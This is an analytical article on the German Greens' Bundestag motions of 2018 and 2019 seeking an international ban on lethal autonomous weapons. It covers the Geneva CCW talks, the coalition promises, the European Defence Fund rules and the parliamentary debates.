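# The German Greens' Bundestag motions for an international ban on autonomous weapons

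## The coalition's promise and the Greens' first questions, 2013 to 2018

In the 19th German Bundestag, which sat from 2017 to 2021, the opposition group Bündnis 90/Die Grünen (the Greens) introduced motions calling on the federal government to work for an international ban on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), which select and attack targets without human intervention. The two main motions were one on EU defence funding in November 2018 and one on a United Nations treaty in June 2019.

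The governing parties had promised in their coalition agreements of 2013 and 2018 to outlaw autonomous weapons. At the UN talks in Geneva, however, Germany proposed a political declaration, a joint statement by states that is not legally binding. The Greens first pressed the government on this discrepancy in written questions in mid-2018, before introducing their motions.

### Autonomous weapons and the Geneva talks

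States have no agreed definition of LAWS. According to the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, campaigners usually describe them as weapons that can select and attack targets, including people, without a human operator's direct involvement. How much involvement takes a weapon out of the category is disputed. A missile-defence system can detect an incoming rocket and fire at it within seconds while a soldier watches a screen, and it is unclear whether that soldier is in control. Armies already own many such systems. Marius Pletsch, a peace campaigner writing for the German anti-militarist research group Informationsstelle Militarisierung (IMI, 2019), cites a SIPRI count of 381 systems with autonomous functions. Because a technical definition has been so hard to find, many diplomats instead ask for meaningful human control, the standard that a person must keep real influence over the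 selection and attack of targets.

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty on weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. It had 125 parties in 2019. Its prohibitions are in separate protocols, each for one kind of weapon. Advocates of a ban on LAWS often cite the 1995 protocol against lasers designed to blind people permanently, because states agreed on it as a preventive measure.

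The CCW's parties decide by consensus, so a single determined state can stop a new protocol. Resistance from the leading military powers stopped one on cluster munitions, and Norway then led willing states through a separate process to a treaty that opened for signature in 2008. Canada, Belgium and Germany were among the states that had also gone outside the CCW over anti-personnel mines in the 1990s. Pletsch explains in his piece for IMI that the CCW still has advantages, because a rule that all its parties accept has the support of many states from the start and can over time become customary law, which binds even states that never signed. A treaty made elsewhere can be stricter, but it leaves out the countries that objected.

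The Dutch peace organisation PAX recounts in *Convergence* (2019) how autonomous weapons came onto this agenda. In November 2013 the parties agreed to hold a first informal meeting of experts the following year. In December 2016 they set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) to "explore and agree on possible recommendations". The group has met since 2017, but it can only make recommendations. Before treaty negotiations can begin, the parties have to issue a mandate, again by consensus.

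### What an opposition motion can do

A motion (Antrag) is a text that a parliamentary group asks the Bundestag to adopt as its own resolution. It usually contains a set of findings and a list of demands under the formula "fordert die Bundesregierung auf" (calls on the federal government). If the Bundestag adopts the motion, the demands carry the political weight of the whole house. They do not become law, and the government remains legally free to act otherwise, particularly in foreign policy, where it conducts the negotiations. An opposition group can use a motion to bring a subject before the house, oblige the other groups to take a position and put a detailed alternative on record, but it needs votes from the majority to get the text adopted.

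From 2017 to 2021, the Christian Democrats (CDU), their Bavarian sister party (CSU) and the Social Democrats (SPD) held that majority, with 399 of 709 seats. The Greens had 67. The same three parties had governed together since 2013. Coalition partners in Germany normally vote as a bloc, so a Green motion could fail even if individual members of the majority agreed with it.

The Greens did not need a majority to get information from the government, because a parliamentary group can submit a minor interpellation (Kleine Anfrage), a list of questions that the government answers in writing. The Bundestag prints motions and answers as numbered documents called Drucksachen.

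### The promise of 2013 and its second version

The Greens' own demand is slightly older than the coalition's. On 24 April 2013, under the previous government, Brugger, Beck and colleagues (2013) asked the Bundestag to rule out armed drones for the German armed forces (*Keine bewaffneten Drohnen für die Bundeswehr*, Drucksache 17/13235). The motion was mainly about drones, but one passage dealt with autonomy. The Greens warned that governments might point to complex machines and their programming to obscure who is responsible for breaches of the laws of war. They also called it an open question how growing automation would affect the ability to tell combatants from civilians. They wanted rules that reserve the decision to use armed force to humans, and a "process" leading to the Ächtung, or outlawing, of autonomous armed unmanned systems. They set no deadline and did not specify a treaty.

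CDU, CSU and SPD signed their coalition agreement on 16 December 2013, as Hildebrandt and Weichold note in *Politikwechsel sieht anders aus*. The parties promised to work for "eine völkerrechtliche Ächtung vollautomatisierter Waffensysteme", an outlawing under international law of fully automated weapons that take the decision to use force away from humans. The promise comes at the end of a sentence on drones, and *Ulrich Freys Kritik zum Koalitionsvertrag Union* explains that this sentence settled a disagreement, because CDU and CSU had wanted to buy unmanned aircraft for combat. As a compromise, the partners rejected unlawful killings with armed drones and promised arms control for unmanned aircraft, and they included the line on automated weapons alongside. The coalition and the Greens therefore held very similar positions on autonomous weapons in 2013, and the coalition's wording was,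 if anything, firmer.

After the 2017 election the three parties negotiated a new coalition agreement, *Ein neuer Aufbruch für Europa* (2018), dated 7 February 2018. On page 149 of the version that the Bundesregierung (federal government) published as *Koalitionsvertrag* (2018), they reject autonomous weapons that are beyond human control and add: "Wir wollen sie weltweit ächten" (we want to outlaw them worldwide).

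The word Ächtung expresses strong moral condemnation but has little fixed legal meaning. A treaty prohibiting a weapon is an Ächtung, but a declaration in which most states condemn the weapon could also be called one. Neither coalition agreement specifies whether the parties wanted to stop development and possession or only use, or what Germany should do if the CCW stayed deadlocked. The 2013 agreement refers to an Ächtung under international law, while the 2018 agreement refers only to a worldwide one. The 2018 agreement also replaced "fully automated" weapons with "autonomous" ones, a change that the government's later definitions made important.

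The Greens agreed with the coalition's goal at this point. In a Bundestag debate on disarmament on 19 April 2018, the Green member Keul (2018) welcomed the government's stated aim of outlawing autonomous weapons but opposed the plan to acquire armed drones.

### The Franco-German paper of November 2017

Germany had by then set out how it meant to pursue the aim in a joint working paper with France, submitted for the GGE's first session in November 2017. The paper is number WP.4 in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2017 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. The government later summarised the proposal in an answer to the Greens, which the Bundestag printed as *Regulierung von Autonomen Waffensystemen* (2018).

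The first step would be a political declaration by the CCW's parties setting out the principle of effective human control over all future LAWS. Transparency measures would build on this declaration. The parties would also create a scientific advisory body within the CCW to exchange information on current technology, and a military code of conduct would follow. None of these steps would legally bind states. The government continued to call Ächtung its goal, but it described no step at which negotiations on a prohibition would begin.

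*In pursuit of the unizonk* (Acheson, 2017) reported that most participating states wanted concrete action, and that most of these wanted a legally binding instrument. At least 22 favoured an outright prohibition. Belgium, Italy, Latvia, the Netherlands, Poland, Spain and Switzerland supported a political declaration, and Latvia and Poland also liked the Franco-German idea of a technical expert body. Argentina, Brazil and Chile would accept a declaration as an interim step, and Chile wanted it to include a moratorium. The Non-Aligned Movement, a large bloc of mostly developing countries, answered that no voluntary measure could replace a treaty.

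China supported neither a declaration nor a code of conduct. Russia opposed any concrete result, even a provisional one, and specifically objected to the political declaration. The United States did not want to consider tangible outcomes yet. France and Germany had asked for less than a treaty to win over the states that would block one, but several of those states were unwilling to accept even that.

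### The government's answer of July 2018

A few weeks after the April debate, Keul, her colleagues Agnieszka Brugger and Tobias Lindner, and the Green parliamentary group submitted a minor interpellation on autonomous weapons. They asked what the coalition had done since 2013 to keep its promise, and whether diplomacy could keep pace with investment in the technology. The Foreign Office replied on 2 July 2018, and the reply appeared two days later as Drucksache 19/3219.

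The government said it had played a leading part in bringing about the informal talks of 2014. It had chaired the talks in 2015 and 2016, and it was funding an international panel of researchers who presented their findings alongside the Geneva sessions. The EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, also credited German and French leadership with laying the groundwork for the GGE. The government conceded that the discussions had so far fallen short of its aim of concrete progress towards an Ächtung.

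Before its first answer, the government set out a narrow definition on which much of the rest of its reply depends. It confined its replies to "conceivable future" weapons that are entirely removed from human power of decision over life and death. It excluded weapons with autonomous sub-functions, giving mine clearance, the disposal of explosives and military protection systems as examples. This definition fits badly with the declaration Germany was proposing, since a weapon entirely removed from human decision cannot also be under effective human control. Elsewhere in the reply, the government avoided the difficulty by speaking of human control over all future weapons systems.

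This definition allowed the government to state that the Bundeswehr had no autonomous or partly autonomous weapons. It said the Bundeswehr's systems were either remote-controlled or automated, meaning that they followed pre-programmed algorithms and so did not decide over life and death independently. The Greens had asked for an exact list of weapons and did not get one. Whether the government's statement is true depends on where automation ends and autonomy begins. A reader who counts a protection system that fires on its own as partly autonomous would disagree with it.

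In his article for IMI, Pletsch objected to this line between automated and autonomous. He describes a German definition put forward in Geneva under which a system counts as autonomous only if it can, for example, assess a changing situation without relying on preset targets, and reason and decide about the best way to reach its goal. The definition also includes learning and even self-awareness. Because such machines are a long way off, he argues, the definition makes the problem look less urgent and lets planned European combat aircraft and tanks with unmanned companions escape scrutiny. He also sees a contradiction with the 2013 agreement, in which the coalition had set out to outlaw "fully automated" systems. Pletsch writes as a campaigner, but he has a point about the wording, since by 2018 "automated" had become the term for acceptable weapons, though the coalition had used it in 2013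 for those it wanted to ban.

The Greens also asked whether Germany would ban autonomous weapons under national law, regardless of what happened abroad. The government replied that it planned no further legislation to carry out the coalition agreement because international humanitarian law and arms control agreements already bound Germany. But existing law did not specifically prohibit LAWS, which was the reason for seeking an Ächtung.

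A similar problem arose over EU funding. The Greens asked whether the government shared the European Parliament's position that autonomous weapons should be ineligible for a new European defence industry programme. The government agreed that the programme should exclude products prohibited by international law, but this would not exclude autonomous weapons as a category until a ban existed. It added that the European Defence Fund was supporting no research on LAWS and that no European or national projects were planned.

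The government still aimed for an international Ächtung, but argued that the interests of the CCW's parties differed too widely for one to appear achievable at that time. It said the Franco-German paper could help bridge these differences and keep hardened positions from stalling the negotiations. According to the government, other states had received the paper with interest, and its options might encourage all parties, including the reluctant ones, to take steps in the right direction. Germany would therefore seek a mandate for the GGE to negotiate a political declaration on human control, and then work towards transparency measures and the code of conduct.

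This position is coherent, and a declaration backed by the major military powers might well be worth more than a treaty without them. Its weakness is that, under the consensus rule, a mandate to negotiate a declaration needed the same unanimity as one to negotiate a ban, and Russia and China had already spoken against a declaration in November.

The Greens' most pointed question was whether Germany would press for an official mandate to negotiate a prohibition treaty from 2019. The government referred them to an earlier answer, in which it had described the reception of the Franco-German paper and called its options the only concrete suggestions so far for the GGE's work in 2019. It had also noted that the parties would first have to extend the group in November 2018. It did not say whether it would seek a mandate for a ban. It had handled a question about the European Parliament's call to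 prohibit the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons in the same way.

At the GGE's meeting in August 2018, Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed negotiations on a legally binding instrument to guarantee meaningful human control, according to PAX's *Crunch Time* (2019). France and Germany stayed with their declaration instead. Australia, Israel, Russia, South Korea and the United States considered any concrete measure premature.

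The European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), a think tank, judged in *Débat en Allemagne et en Europe sur les « robots tueurs »* that Germany had chosen a position "aimed at pleasing everyone". The public disliked military force, while the government hoped to make Germany a leader in artificial intelligence and wanted to stay in step with France, which would not support a full ban. Frank Sauer, an expert on autonomous weapons who attended the August meeting with a group campaigning for a ban, told ECFR that he thought the declaration was a good first step but worried that some states would sign up to it to make it the last step. The meeting ended with a recommendation to continue non-binding talks.

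## What the motions of 2018 and 2019 demanded

Katja Keul, who had signed the written questions of mid-2018, led the sponsors of both motions. According to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Report on Activities* (2020), she also led the effort in July 2019 to get the parliamentary assembly of the OSCE, a security organisation of 57 states, to call for negotiations on a ban. The next month she became the first member of any parliament to take part in the Geneva talks.

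### An opinion on the European Defence Fund

Drucksache 19/5895, dated 20 November 2018, deals with one paragraph of a planned EU law. In June 2018 the European Commission had proposed a European Defence Fund of more than 13 billion euros for joint defence research and development from 2021 to 2027. Keul, Bause and colleagues (2018) had several objections to the fund, including to its legal basis, but limited their motion, *Keine Förderung Letaler Autonomer Waffensysteme durch den Europäischen Verteidigungsfonds*, to a single point of disarmament policy, that the fund should not pay for LAWS.

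The Greens drafted the motion as an opinion under Article 23(3) of the Basic Law, the German constitution. This article requires the government to let the Bundestag state a position before Germany takes part in EU lawmaking, and to take that position into account in the negotiations. Under an implementing statute, the government must base its negotiations on the opinion, but may depart from it for important reasons of foreign or European policy. An opinion would therefore have carried more legal weight than an ordinary resolution, but it needed the same majority.

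Article 11(6) of the Commission's draft barred funding for products and technologies prohibited by international law. This wording came from a compromise over a smaller forerunner, a 500-million-euro programme for 2019 and 2020. In those talks, the European Parliament had wanted to name the excluded weapons one by one but settled for the general reference to international law. The Greens asked the German government to push for Parliament's original list in the Council, where the member states' ministers negotiate. The list covered weapons of mass destruction, cluster munitions, anti-personnel mines, incendiary weapons including white phosphorus, depleted-uranium ammunition, and "vollständig autonome Waffen, die es ermöglichen Angriffe ohne menschliche Kontrolle durchzuführen" (fully autonomous weapons that make it possible to carry out attacks without human control). A further sentence would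 have barred funding for small arms meant mainly for export.

The general reference had the weakness already visible in the government's answer of July 2018. It would let an official reject an application to develop anti-personnel mines, which a treaty prohibits, but not one to develop an autonomous weapon. The Greens said the draft only told the EU to respect international law, which it has to do anyway. Their reading was sound, and the gap remains. *Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (2026), a paper by the Bundestag's research service, finds that no treaty regulates LAWS and that such systems do not in themselves violate international law.

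The Greens overstated what a ban covers when they wrote that outlawing a weapon always includes research, development, production and use. The CCW protocol on blinding lasers prohibits use and transfer but not development, and a treaty on LAWS could be just as narrow. The Greens also argued that the EU would undercut talks it supports if it paid companies to build the weapons under discussion, and this argument does not depend on what a ban covers.

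### What the EU adopted

The Greens could cite a non-binding resolution of 12 September 2018, in which the European Parliament called for an international ban on LAWS by 566 votes to 47, with 73 abstentions. The summary of the European Parliament's *Resolution on autonomous weapon systems* (2018) lists six political groups as sponsors, from the Christian Democrats to the Left. Parliament defined LAWS as weapons without meaningful human control over their critical functions, and it wanted the EU states to agree on a common position before the CCW parties met that November. The Greens' group in the European Parliament, which had initiated the resolution, also wanted to keep Defence Fund money out of such weapons, according to Greens/EFA's *European Parliament to call for a ban on killer robots* (2018).

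They largely succeeded on that last point. The fund's final rules, *Regulation (EU) 2021/697* (2021), keep the general reference to international law, now in Article 10(6), and add that the fund may not pay for developing lethal autonomous weapons that strike people "without the possibility for meaningful human control" over how they select and engage targets. The fund may still finance early-warning systems and countermeasures for defensive purposes.

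In *The European Defence Fund*, Anna Turek (2024), a lawyer at the European Parliament writing in a personal capacity, traces how the sentence changed. Parliament's first amendment covered weapons without meaningful human control over "selecting and attacking individual targets", whatever those targets were. The narrower final version applies only to strikes against humans, makes exceptions for defensive systems, and requires only that control be possible. A company could argue that a weapon with a supervised mode meets this condition even if soldiers will mostly run it unsupervised. The final version also omits the sentence on small arms and the other weapons on the list that the Greens had copied into their motion.

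All 27 member states voted for the regulation. Turek notes that some of them had opposed the phrase "meaningful human control" in international talks but now accepted it as a legal test. She calls the regulation the first binding international act to explicitly address autonomy in weapons. It governs only EU funding, so any member state may still develop a weapon excluded from that funding at its own expense.

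Enforcement starts with the applicant consortium, which assesses the ethics of its own project and states, among other things, which functions of a weapon will be autonomous. The Commission then screens the proposal with independent experts and examines it further if it raises serious issues. ENAAT (2025), a European network of campaigners against the arms trade, calls the self-assessments "a box-ticking exercise". It also notes that the EU excluded no companies in the fund's 2021 round, but that remark concerns general financial rules and doesn't show that money reached autonomous weapons. Turek recommends that officials explain in international discussions how they apply the test of meaningful human control.

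### Five demands for a treaty

The second motion, Drucksache 19/10637 of 5 June 2019, is broader. Keul, Brugger and colleagues (2019), in *Für einen VN-Verbotsvertrag*, called on the government to:

- speak out explicitly for a ban on LAWS;
- work within the CCW for the opening of negotiations on a ban, and demand that they lead to a binding treaty;
- impose a national moratorium on developing and buying such weapons until an instrument of international law exists, as Christof Heyns had proposed in 2013;
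- press other EU states to declare the same moratorium;
- work towards a common position of the EU Council in favour of a comprehensive Ächtung under international law.

The government could have met the first demand with a speech. The second was harder to meet because the CCW decides by consensus. A German call for a treaty would have added a large European state to the supporters of a ban, but Russia or the United States could still have blocked the mandate. The Greens did not ask the government to join a treaty process outside the CCW if that happened, although states had taken this route with landmines and cluster munitions. The fifth demand faced a similar obstacle, because EU states decide foreign policy positions unanimously and France did not support a full ban. It still had some expert support. In *Präventive Regulierung autonomer Waffensysteme*, a study for the Berlin institute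 SWP, Dahlmann and Dickow (2019) judged that a common EU position requiring human control could have a decisive influence on the Geneva talks.

The moratorium was the only demand that Germany could have carried out alone, and the Greens described its origin loosely. Heyns was the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, an independent expert who reported to the Human Rights Council. His *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2013) recommended national moratoria on "at least" the testing, manufacture, transfer, purchase, deployment and use of lethal autonomous robots until states had agreed on an international framework. The Greens' list began with development, which Heyns's did not include, and left out testing, transfer and use. Adding development was compatible with his proposal, since "at least" allows a state to go further, but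 the omissions made the Greens' moratorium a different one. Under their version the Bundeswehr could have kept and used any such weapon it already owned.

Heyns called his report "a call for pause" and left open whether a ban or a lesser restriction should follow, whereas the Greens had already decided that the pause should end in a ban. Heyns thought it foreseeable that autonomous weapons could comply with the laws of war in some circumstances, especially alongside human soldiers, and he put the burden of proof on those who wanted to use them.

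### The case for urgency

In the 2019 motion, the Greens call for a ban because they expect autonomous weapons to lower the threshold for military conflict, raise the danger of massive violations of international law and set off a new arms race. They make these claims in a single sentence, without evidence or examples. They concede that new technology may also bring opportunities for security policy, but they do not discuss the opposing arguments, which the Bundestag's research service summarises as greater precision, higher speed and fewer human errors.

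The Greens argue that the more countries invest in military AI, the harder it becomes to reverse the automation already reached. They also suspect that the Geneva talks are stalling partly because some states want to use the delay to catch up technologically, for example with drone swarms. Heyns had made a similar case in 2013, arguing that a weapon's risks are hard to know before it exists and that vested interests may prevent control once it does. He recalled that armies first used aeroplanes and drones only for surveillance and later dropped their reservations about arming them.

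The Greens add that manufacturers can build autonomous weapons without AI, cheaply and in large numbers, which creates an enormous risk of proliferation. That risk is a good reason to want rules, but a ban would be harder to enforce because inspectors would have to look for cheap devices made from ordinary parts. Heyns had warned that such weapons might be difficult to restrict because they combine many multipurpose technologies. The motion does not demand verification. The Greens took up the problem that November, when *Stop Killer Robots* (Schäfer 2019), a motion to their party conference co-sponsored by Keul, called for an international organisation to monitor military AI.

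In the motion, the Greens accused the German government of breaking its word. They said its proposal in Geneva, "lediglich eine unverbindliche, politische Absichtserklärung" (merely a non-binding political declaration of intent), contradicted its public statements. The phrase comes almost unchanged from a letter of 10 March 2019 to Foreign Minister Heiko Maas, in which the German branch of Stop Killer Robots (2019) made the same accusation. The signatories included Human Rights Watch, Greenpeace, Oxfam and the Protestant aid agency Brot für die Welt. They also asked for an explicit commitment to a ban, treaty negotiations and a national moratorium, and the motion's first three demands largely repeat these requests.

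The charge is stronger against the 2013 coalition agreement, which refers to international law, than against the looser wording of 2018. Maas had told the United Nations in September 2018 that states should support his initiative before it was too late. The German letter describes this as an initiative for an Ächtung of fully autonomous weapons, while the campaign's English report describes it as a call for a "ban". The government could defend its declaration as a step towards an Ächtung, but hardly as the fulfilment of a call for a ban.

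### The supporting claims

To show that Germany would not be alone, the Greens listed states, companies, scientists and churches that opposed autonomous weapons. Some entries need correcting, but others are accurate. Heinrich Bedford-Strohm, the head of Germany's Protestant churches, called for a ban in March 2019. In an Ipsos survey published that January, 72 percent of Germans opposed such weapons and 14 percent supported them.

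The figure of 28 states in favour of a ban also appears in the letter to Maas, which includes the Vatican in the count but gives no full list. It is a plausible increase from the 22 that campaigners had counted a year earlier. The 28 make up less than a quarter of the CCW's 125 parties, although the letter adds that a large majority wanted negotiations on some kind of regulation. The Greens named Ireland and Austria as the two EU countries among the 28. By November, Schäfer and her co-sponsors also counted Belgium and Luxembourg as supporters of a treaty, so the number depends on which statements are taken as support.

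The Greens wrote that even the BDI, the federation of German industry, whose members include arms manufacturers, had called for a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots reports that its coordinator met a BDI representative in Berlin and discussed a five-page position paper in which the federation urged the government to work for a treaty. BDI (2019), the programme for an event that February, was more cautious. It said that weighty ethical reasons spoke against using partly and above all fully autonomous weapons, but did not mention a treaty. The Greens' claim is probably right, though the evidence for the treaty demand comes from campaigners. Parts of the industry still hold this position. trend.at's *Rheinmetall-Chef ist für Verbot von KI-Waffeneinsatz* (2026) reports that Armin Papperger, head of the arms manufacturer Rheinmetall, wants global rules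 to ensure that humans decide when to fire.

The Greens also counted 20,000 computer scientists as opponents of autonomous weapons because of their membership in the Gesellschaft für Informatik, a professional association. The association had urged the government to do more for a ban, but nobody had asked each member for their view.

The claim about KAIST, a leading South Korean research university, is the least accurate. According to the motion, KAIST wanted to start a programme on lethal autonomous weapons, and threats of a boycott eventually prevented it. In February 2018 the university opened a research centre for defence and AI with the arms company Hanwha Systems, and the *Korea Times* reported that the centre would join the global competition to develop autonomous arms. More than 50 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, responded with *Open Letter to Professor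 Sung-Chul Shin, President of KAIST* (Walsh, Williams and colleagues, 2018), which said they would not visit KAIST or work with it until its president assured them that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control.

Sung-Chul Shin gave that assurance within hours, denying that KAIST had any intention of developing such weapons. In a statement quoted in Times Higher Education's *Korean university warned of boycott over ‘killer robot’ fears*, he said the centre would work on algorithms for logistics, unmanned navigation and aviation training. The researchers ended the boycott on 9 April, according to Conn (2018) in *AI and Robotics Researchers Boycott South Korea Tech Institute*. KAIST kept the centre, and Park (2018), in *Global AI experts boycott KAIST over 'killer robots'*, reported that the university intended to continue its military AI work. The boycott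 thus won a public pledge from KAIST. It may also have stopped a weapons programme, if the newspaper's first report was right and Shin's denial was false. The Greens presented that report as fact.

### A radar-hunting drone under each definition

Neither motion formally defines LAWS, and their wordings differ from each other and from the government's. A loitering munition illustrates the differences. It is a drone with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target. Suppose a crew launches one towards enemy territory. The drone detects radar signals, compares them with a stored list of enemy types and dives onto the first match without anyone confirming the strike. In one version the crew has no contact with the drone after launch, and in the other an operator can follow it on a screen and call off the attack.

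| Wording | No contact after launch | Operator can call off the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Government, 2018: entirely removed from human decision over life and death | Probably not covered | Not covered |
| 2018 motion, text for the regulation: fully autonomous, makes attacks without human control possible | Probably covered | Unclear |
| 2018 motion, explanation: human intervention in selecting and destroying targets is impossible | Covered | Not covered |
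| 2019 motion: finds and attacks targets, and no human can still intervene | Covered | Not covered |
| 2019 motion, alternative phrase: no genuine human control | Probably covered | Depends on the operator's real influence |
| EU regulation, 2021: no possibility of meaningful human control in strikes against humans | Probably not covered | Not covered |

The government would probably call both versions automated, because people chose the area, the time and the kind of target, and the drone follows a program. The Greens' wordings depend mostly on what happens after launch, so they cover the version without contact. The difference matters for policy because the 2019 motion would have barred Germany from buying this drone, which would not have been an autonomous weapon under the government's definition.

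The version with an operator is harder to classify. If being able to intervene is enough to make a weapon non-autonomous, a manufacturer could take almost any weapon out of the category by adding an abort button. Heyns had already noted that a supervisor may have a veto on paper while the machine decides too fast for anyone to use it, and he counted such a weapon as autonomous. The Greens' phrase "echte menschliche Kontrolle" (genuine human control) suggests a similar view, but they set no minimum time for the operator to intervene and no standard for what the operator must be able to see. In the 2018 text, the words "make it possible" could even cover a drone that usually flies under supervision if it also has an unsupervised mode, though the explanation attached to the motion suggests a narrower reading.

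The motions also leave open whether choosing an area and a type of target before launch already counts as control. If it does, even the drone without contact might escape the ban. The motions also do not settle whether a weapon aimed at equipment is "lethal" when the strike may kill the radar's crew. The EU regulation comes closer to an answer because it mentions strikes against humans, but it doesn't address people who happen to be inside the target either. The regulation exempts defensive systems, while the Greens made no such exception and did not say whether the moratorium would cover a gun that automatically shoots down incoming rockets.

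In January 2019, Dahlmann and Dickow advised the government to define what it meant by human control, for example in a defence ministry strategy paper, before pursuing an Ächtung. The Greens did not demand this in June. In November, Schäfer and her co-sponsors asked for a treaty with binding minimum standards of effective human control but did not propose any standards.

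## Debates, votes and expert evidence, 2018 to 2021

The Bundestag debated the 2019 motion on 27 June that year, three weeks after the Greens introduced it. It is unclear whether the Bundestag ever took a final vote on that motion or on the 2018 motion on the European Defence Fund. The date of any debate on the 2018 motion is also uncertain.

### The debate of 27 June 2019

The treaty motion shared an agenda item with five other texts. According to the contents list of the sitting's minutes (Deutscher Bundestag, *Plenarprotokoll 19/107*, 2019), two concerned the nuclear agreement with Iran, one the American base at Ramstein, and two the INF Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union had given up land-based intermediate-range missiles. The INF Treaty was due to end in August, so autonomous weapons were probably the least pressing subject of the debate.

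The sitting had begun at nine in the morning, and that evening Vice-President Claudia Roth, a Green who had co-sponsored the motion, told members that the sitting would probably run past three in the morning. Many members submitted written speeches for the minutes instead of speaking. Only four spoke on this item: Sevim Dağdelen for Die Linke, Roderich Kiesewetter for CDU/CSU, Armin-Paulus Hampel for the AfD and, last, Katja Keul. Karl-Heinz Brunner and Thomas Hitschler of the SPD, Alexander Müller of the FDP and two other members of CDU/CSU submitted their speeches in writing. As a result, no Social Democrat spoke aloud on a motion that accused their own government of breaking its word.

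A new motion normally goes to one or more committees. The lead committee recommends adopting or rejecting it, and the Bundestag then votes on that recommendation. Die Linke's motion on the Iran agreement, for example, was back in the chamber that night with a recommendation from the Foreign Affairs Committee, while the Green motion was still at the first stage. The contents list includes no roll-call vote on the Green motion, and without one the minutes would show at most how each parliamentary group voted, not how individual members did.

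Motions lapse if the Bundestag has not decided them by the end of an electoral term. If the treaty motion was still in committee, it lapsed when the newly elected Bundestag met in October 2021. The 2018 motion had already lost its practical use in April 2021, when the EU adopted the regulation on the defence fund.

### Where the groups stood

The government had already made the main objection to a treaty motion in July 2018, when it argued that the CCW's members were too far apart to achieve an Ächtung. This objection is weaker than it seems, because the Greens asked Germany to demand negotiations, which it could do whether or not Russia agreed. A better objection is that Germany would have lost its role as a mediator and separated itself from France if it had openly called for a ban. The Greens replied in the motion that some states were using the delay to catch up technologically, so waiting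 helped the states least interested in rules. By June 2019 the Franco-German proposal was 19 months old and had not produced a declaration.

Die Linke had made a broader demand before the Greens did. Its motion of 24 April 2018, *Keine Beschaffung von bewaffneten Drohnen* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2018), called for a binding international ban (Ächtung) on unmanned weapons, both autonomous and remote-controlled. It also wanted all EU states to refrain from buying drones that can carry weapons. The motion responded to the Bundeswehr's plan to acquire the Heron TP, an Israeli drone. The defence committee had taken the acquisition off its agenda in June 2017. The Greens also opposed armed drones, but they kept that dispute out of their 2019 motion. This made the motion easier for the coalition to support, since CDU and CSU wanted the drones and had promised to outlaw only autonomous weapons.

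The AfD and the FDP brought their own texts to the June debate, neither of which concerned autonomous weapons. The AfD proposed a European successor to the INF Treaty, and the FDP wanted to preserve the Iran agreement.

The SPD's position is the hardest to reconcile with its conduct. During the same electoral term, its parliamentary group adopted a position paper calling for a ban on LAWS under international law. Hitschler, Brunner and Weber presented the paper in *Keine Automatisierung der Kriegsführung*. They said that a ban would consistently carry out the coalition's promises of 2013 and 2018, and they rejected the development, procurement and use of such weapons. Hitschler and Brunner had submitted the SPD's written speeches on the Green motion.

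The SPD group thus read the coalition agreements much as the Greens did on the central point. Its rejection of the weapons' use went beyond the Greens' moratorium, which covered only development and purchase.

Coalition discipline explains part of the gap between the paper and the policy. The SPD could not have voted with the Greens against CDU and CSU without breaking the 2018 coalition agreement, which ruled out shifting majorities. But Social Democratic ministers had run the Foreign Office, which conducted the Geneva talks, since December 2013. The SPD was therefore addressing its demand largely to its own minister, Heiko Maas, who could not have committed the whole government to a treaty alone but had more influence over Germany's position than any opposition group.

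### Keul at the OSCE and in Geneva

Keul had more success outside the Bundestag. In July 2019, a few days after the debate, the OSCE's parliamentary assembly passed her resolution in favour of negotiations on a ban. The assembly consists of members of parliament from OSCE states, including Germany, the United States and Russia. It can pass resolutions by majority, so no single delegation could block her text the way a government can block a mandate in the CCW. For the same reason, the resolution was weak evidence of what governments would accept, and it did not bind them.

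Keul (2019), in *Reisebericht UN-Abrüstungskonferenz in Genf*, describes her visit to the Group of Governmental Experts from 19 to 21 August. The experts were trying to agree on proposals for the annual meeting of the CCW's parties in November. Keul reported that 28 states were by then demanding formal negotiations on a legally binding convention, and that the United States, Russia and China firmly rejected such negotiations.

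The Green motion gave the same number, but for states that wanted a ban. The two demands can differ, because a country may want a binding treaty that requires human control and restricts some weapons without wanting to prohibit a whole category. The wording also matters in the case of China, which had told the experts in April 2018 that it favoured a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, though not on developing them.

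### What the experts told the subcommittee

On 6 November 2019 the Foreign Affairs Committee's subcommittee on disarmament, arms control and non-proliferation held a public session on Germany's role in efforts to prohibit or restrict LAWS. The session was meant to prepare for the CCW meeting the following week. Visitors could listen but had no right to speak (Deutscher Bundestag, *Tagesordnung 14. Sitzung*, 2019).

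Four researchers submitted written statements to the subcommittee. Two of the statements, both titled *Schriftliche Stellungnahme zum Tagesordnungspunkt 1*, came from Dahlmann (2019) and Dickow (2019) of SWP, who worked for iPRAW, the international research panel that the German government was funding. The other two came from Frank Sauer of the Bundeswehr University in Munich and Jürgen Altmann, a physicist at the Technical University of Dortmund. Sauer and Altmann belonged to ICRAC, a network of academics that campaigns for a ban. None of the four represented the armed forces or the arms industry, so there was no military witness among them to defend the advantages of autonomy.

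Sauer (2019), in *Schriftliche Stellungnahme zum Thema „Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems“*, began with the many uses that armed forces were finding for AI, among them logistics, predictive maintenance and the early detection of crises. Weapons were one of these uses, but they raised special questions. An attack consists of several steps, such as finding, identifying, tracking and selecting a target, and firing. Sauer's functional definition depends on whether a human or a machine carries out the last of these steps, not on how intelligent the machine is or whether it contains any AI.

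Under this definition, some air-defence systems have been autonomous for decades. A simple ban becomes less plausible, because it would cover these systems and few states would give them up. A legislator who accepts the definition has to decide when a machine may take over the last steps and when a human must keep them. In a 2018 paper for the Federal Academy for Security Policy, a government training institution, Sauer had advised Germany to write guidelines on autonomy for the Bundeswehr as well as to work for international rules.

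Altmann (2019), in a statement with the same title as Sauer's, argued that the international debate paid too little attention to military stability and international security. Most of the discussion in Geneva concerned the laws of war, such as whether a machine can tell a soldier from a civilian, but a weapon that complied with those laws could still make war more likely.

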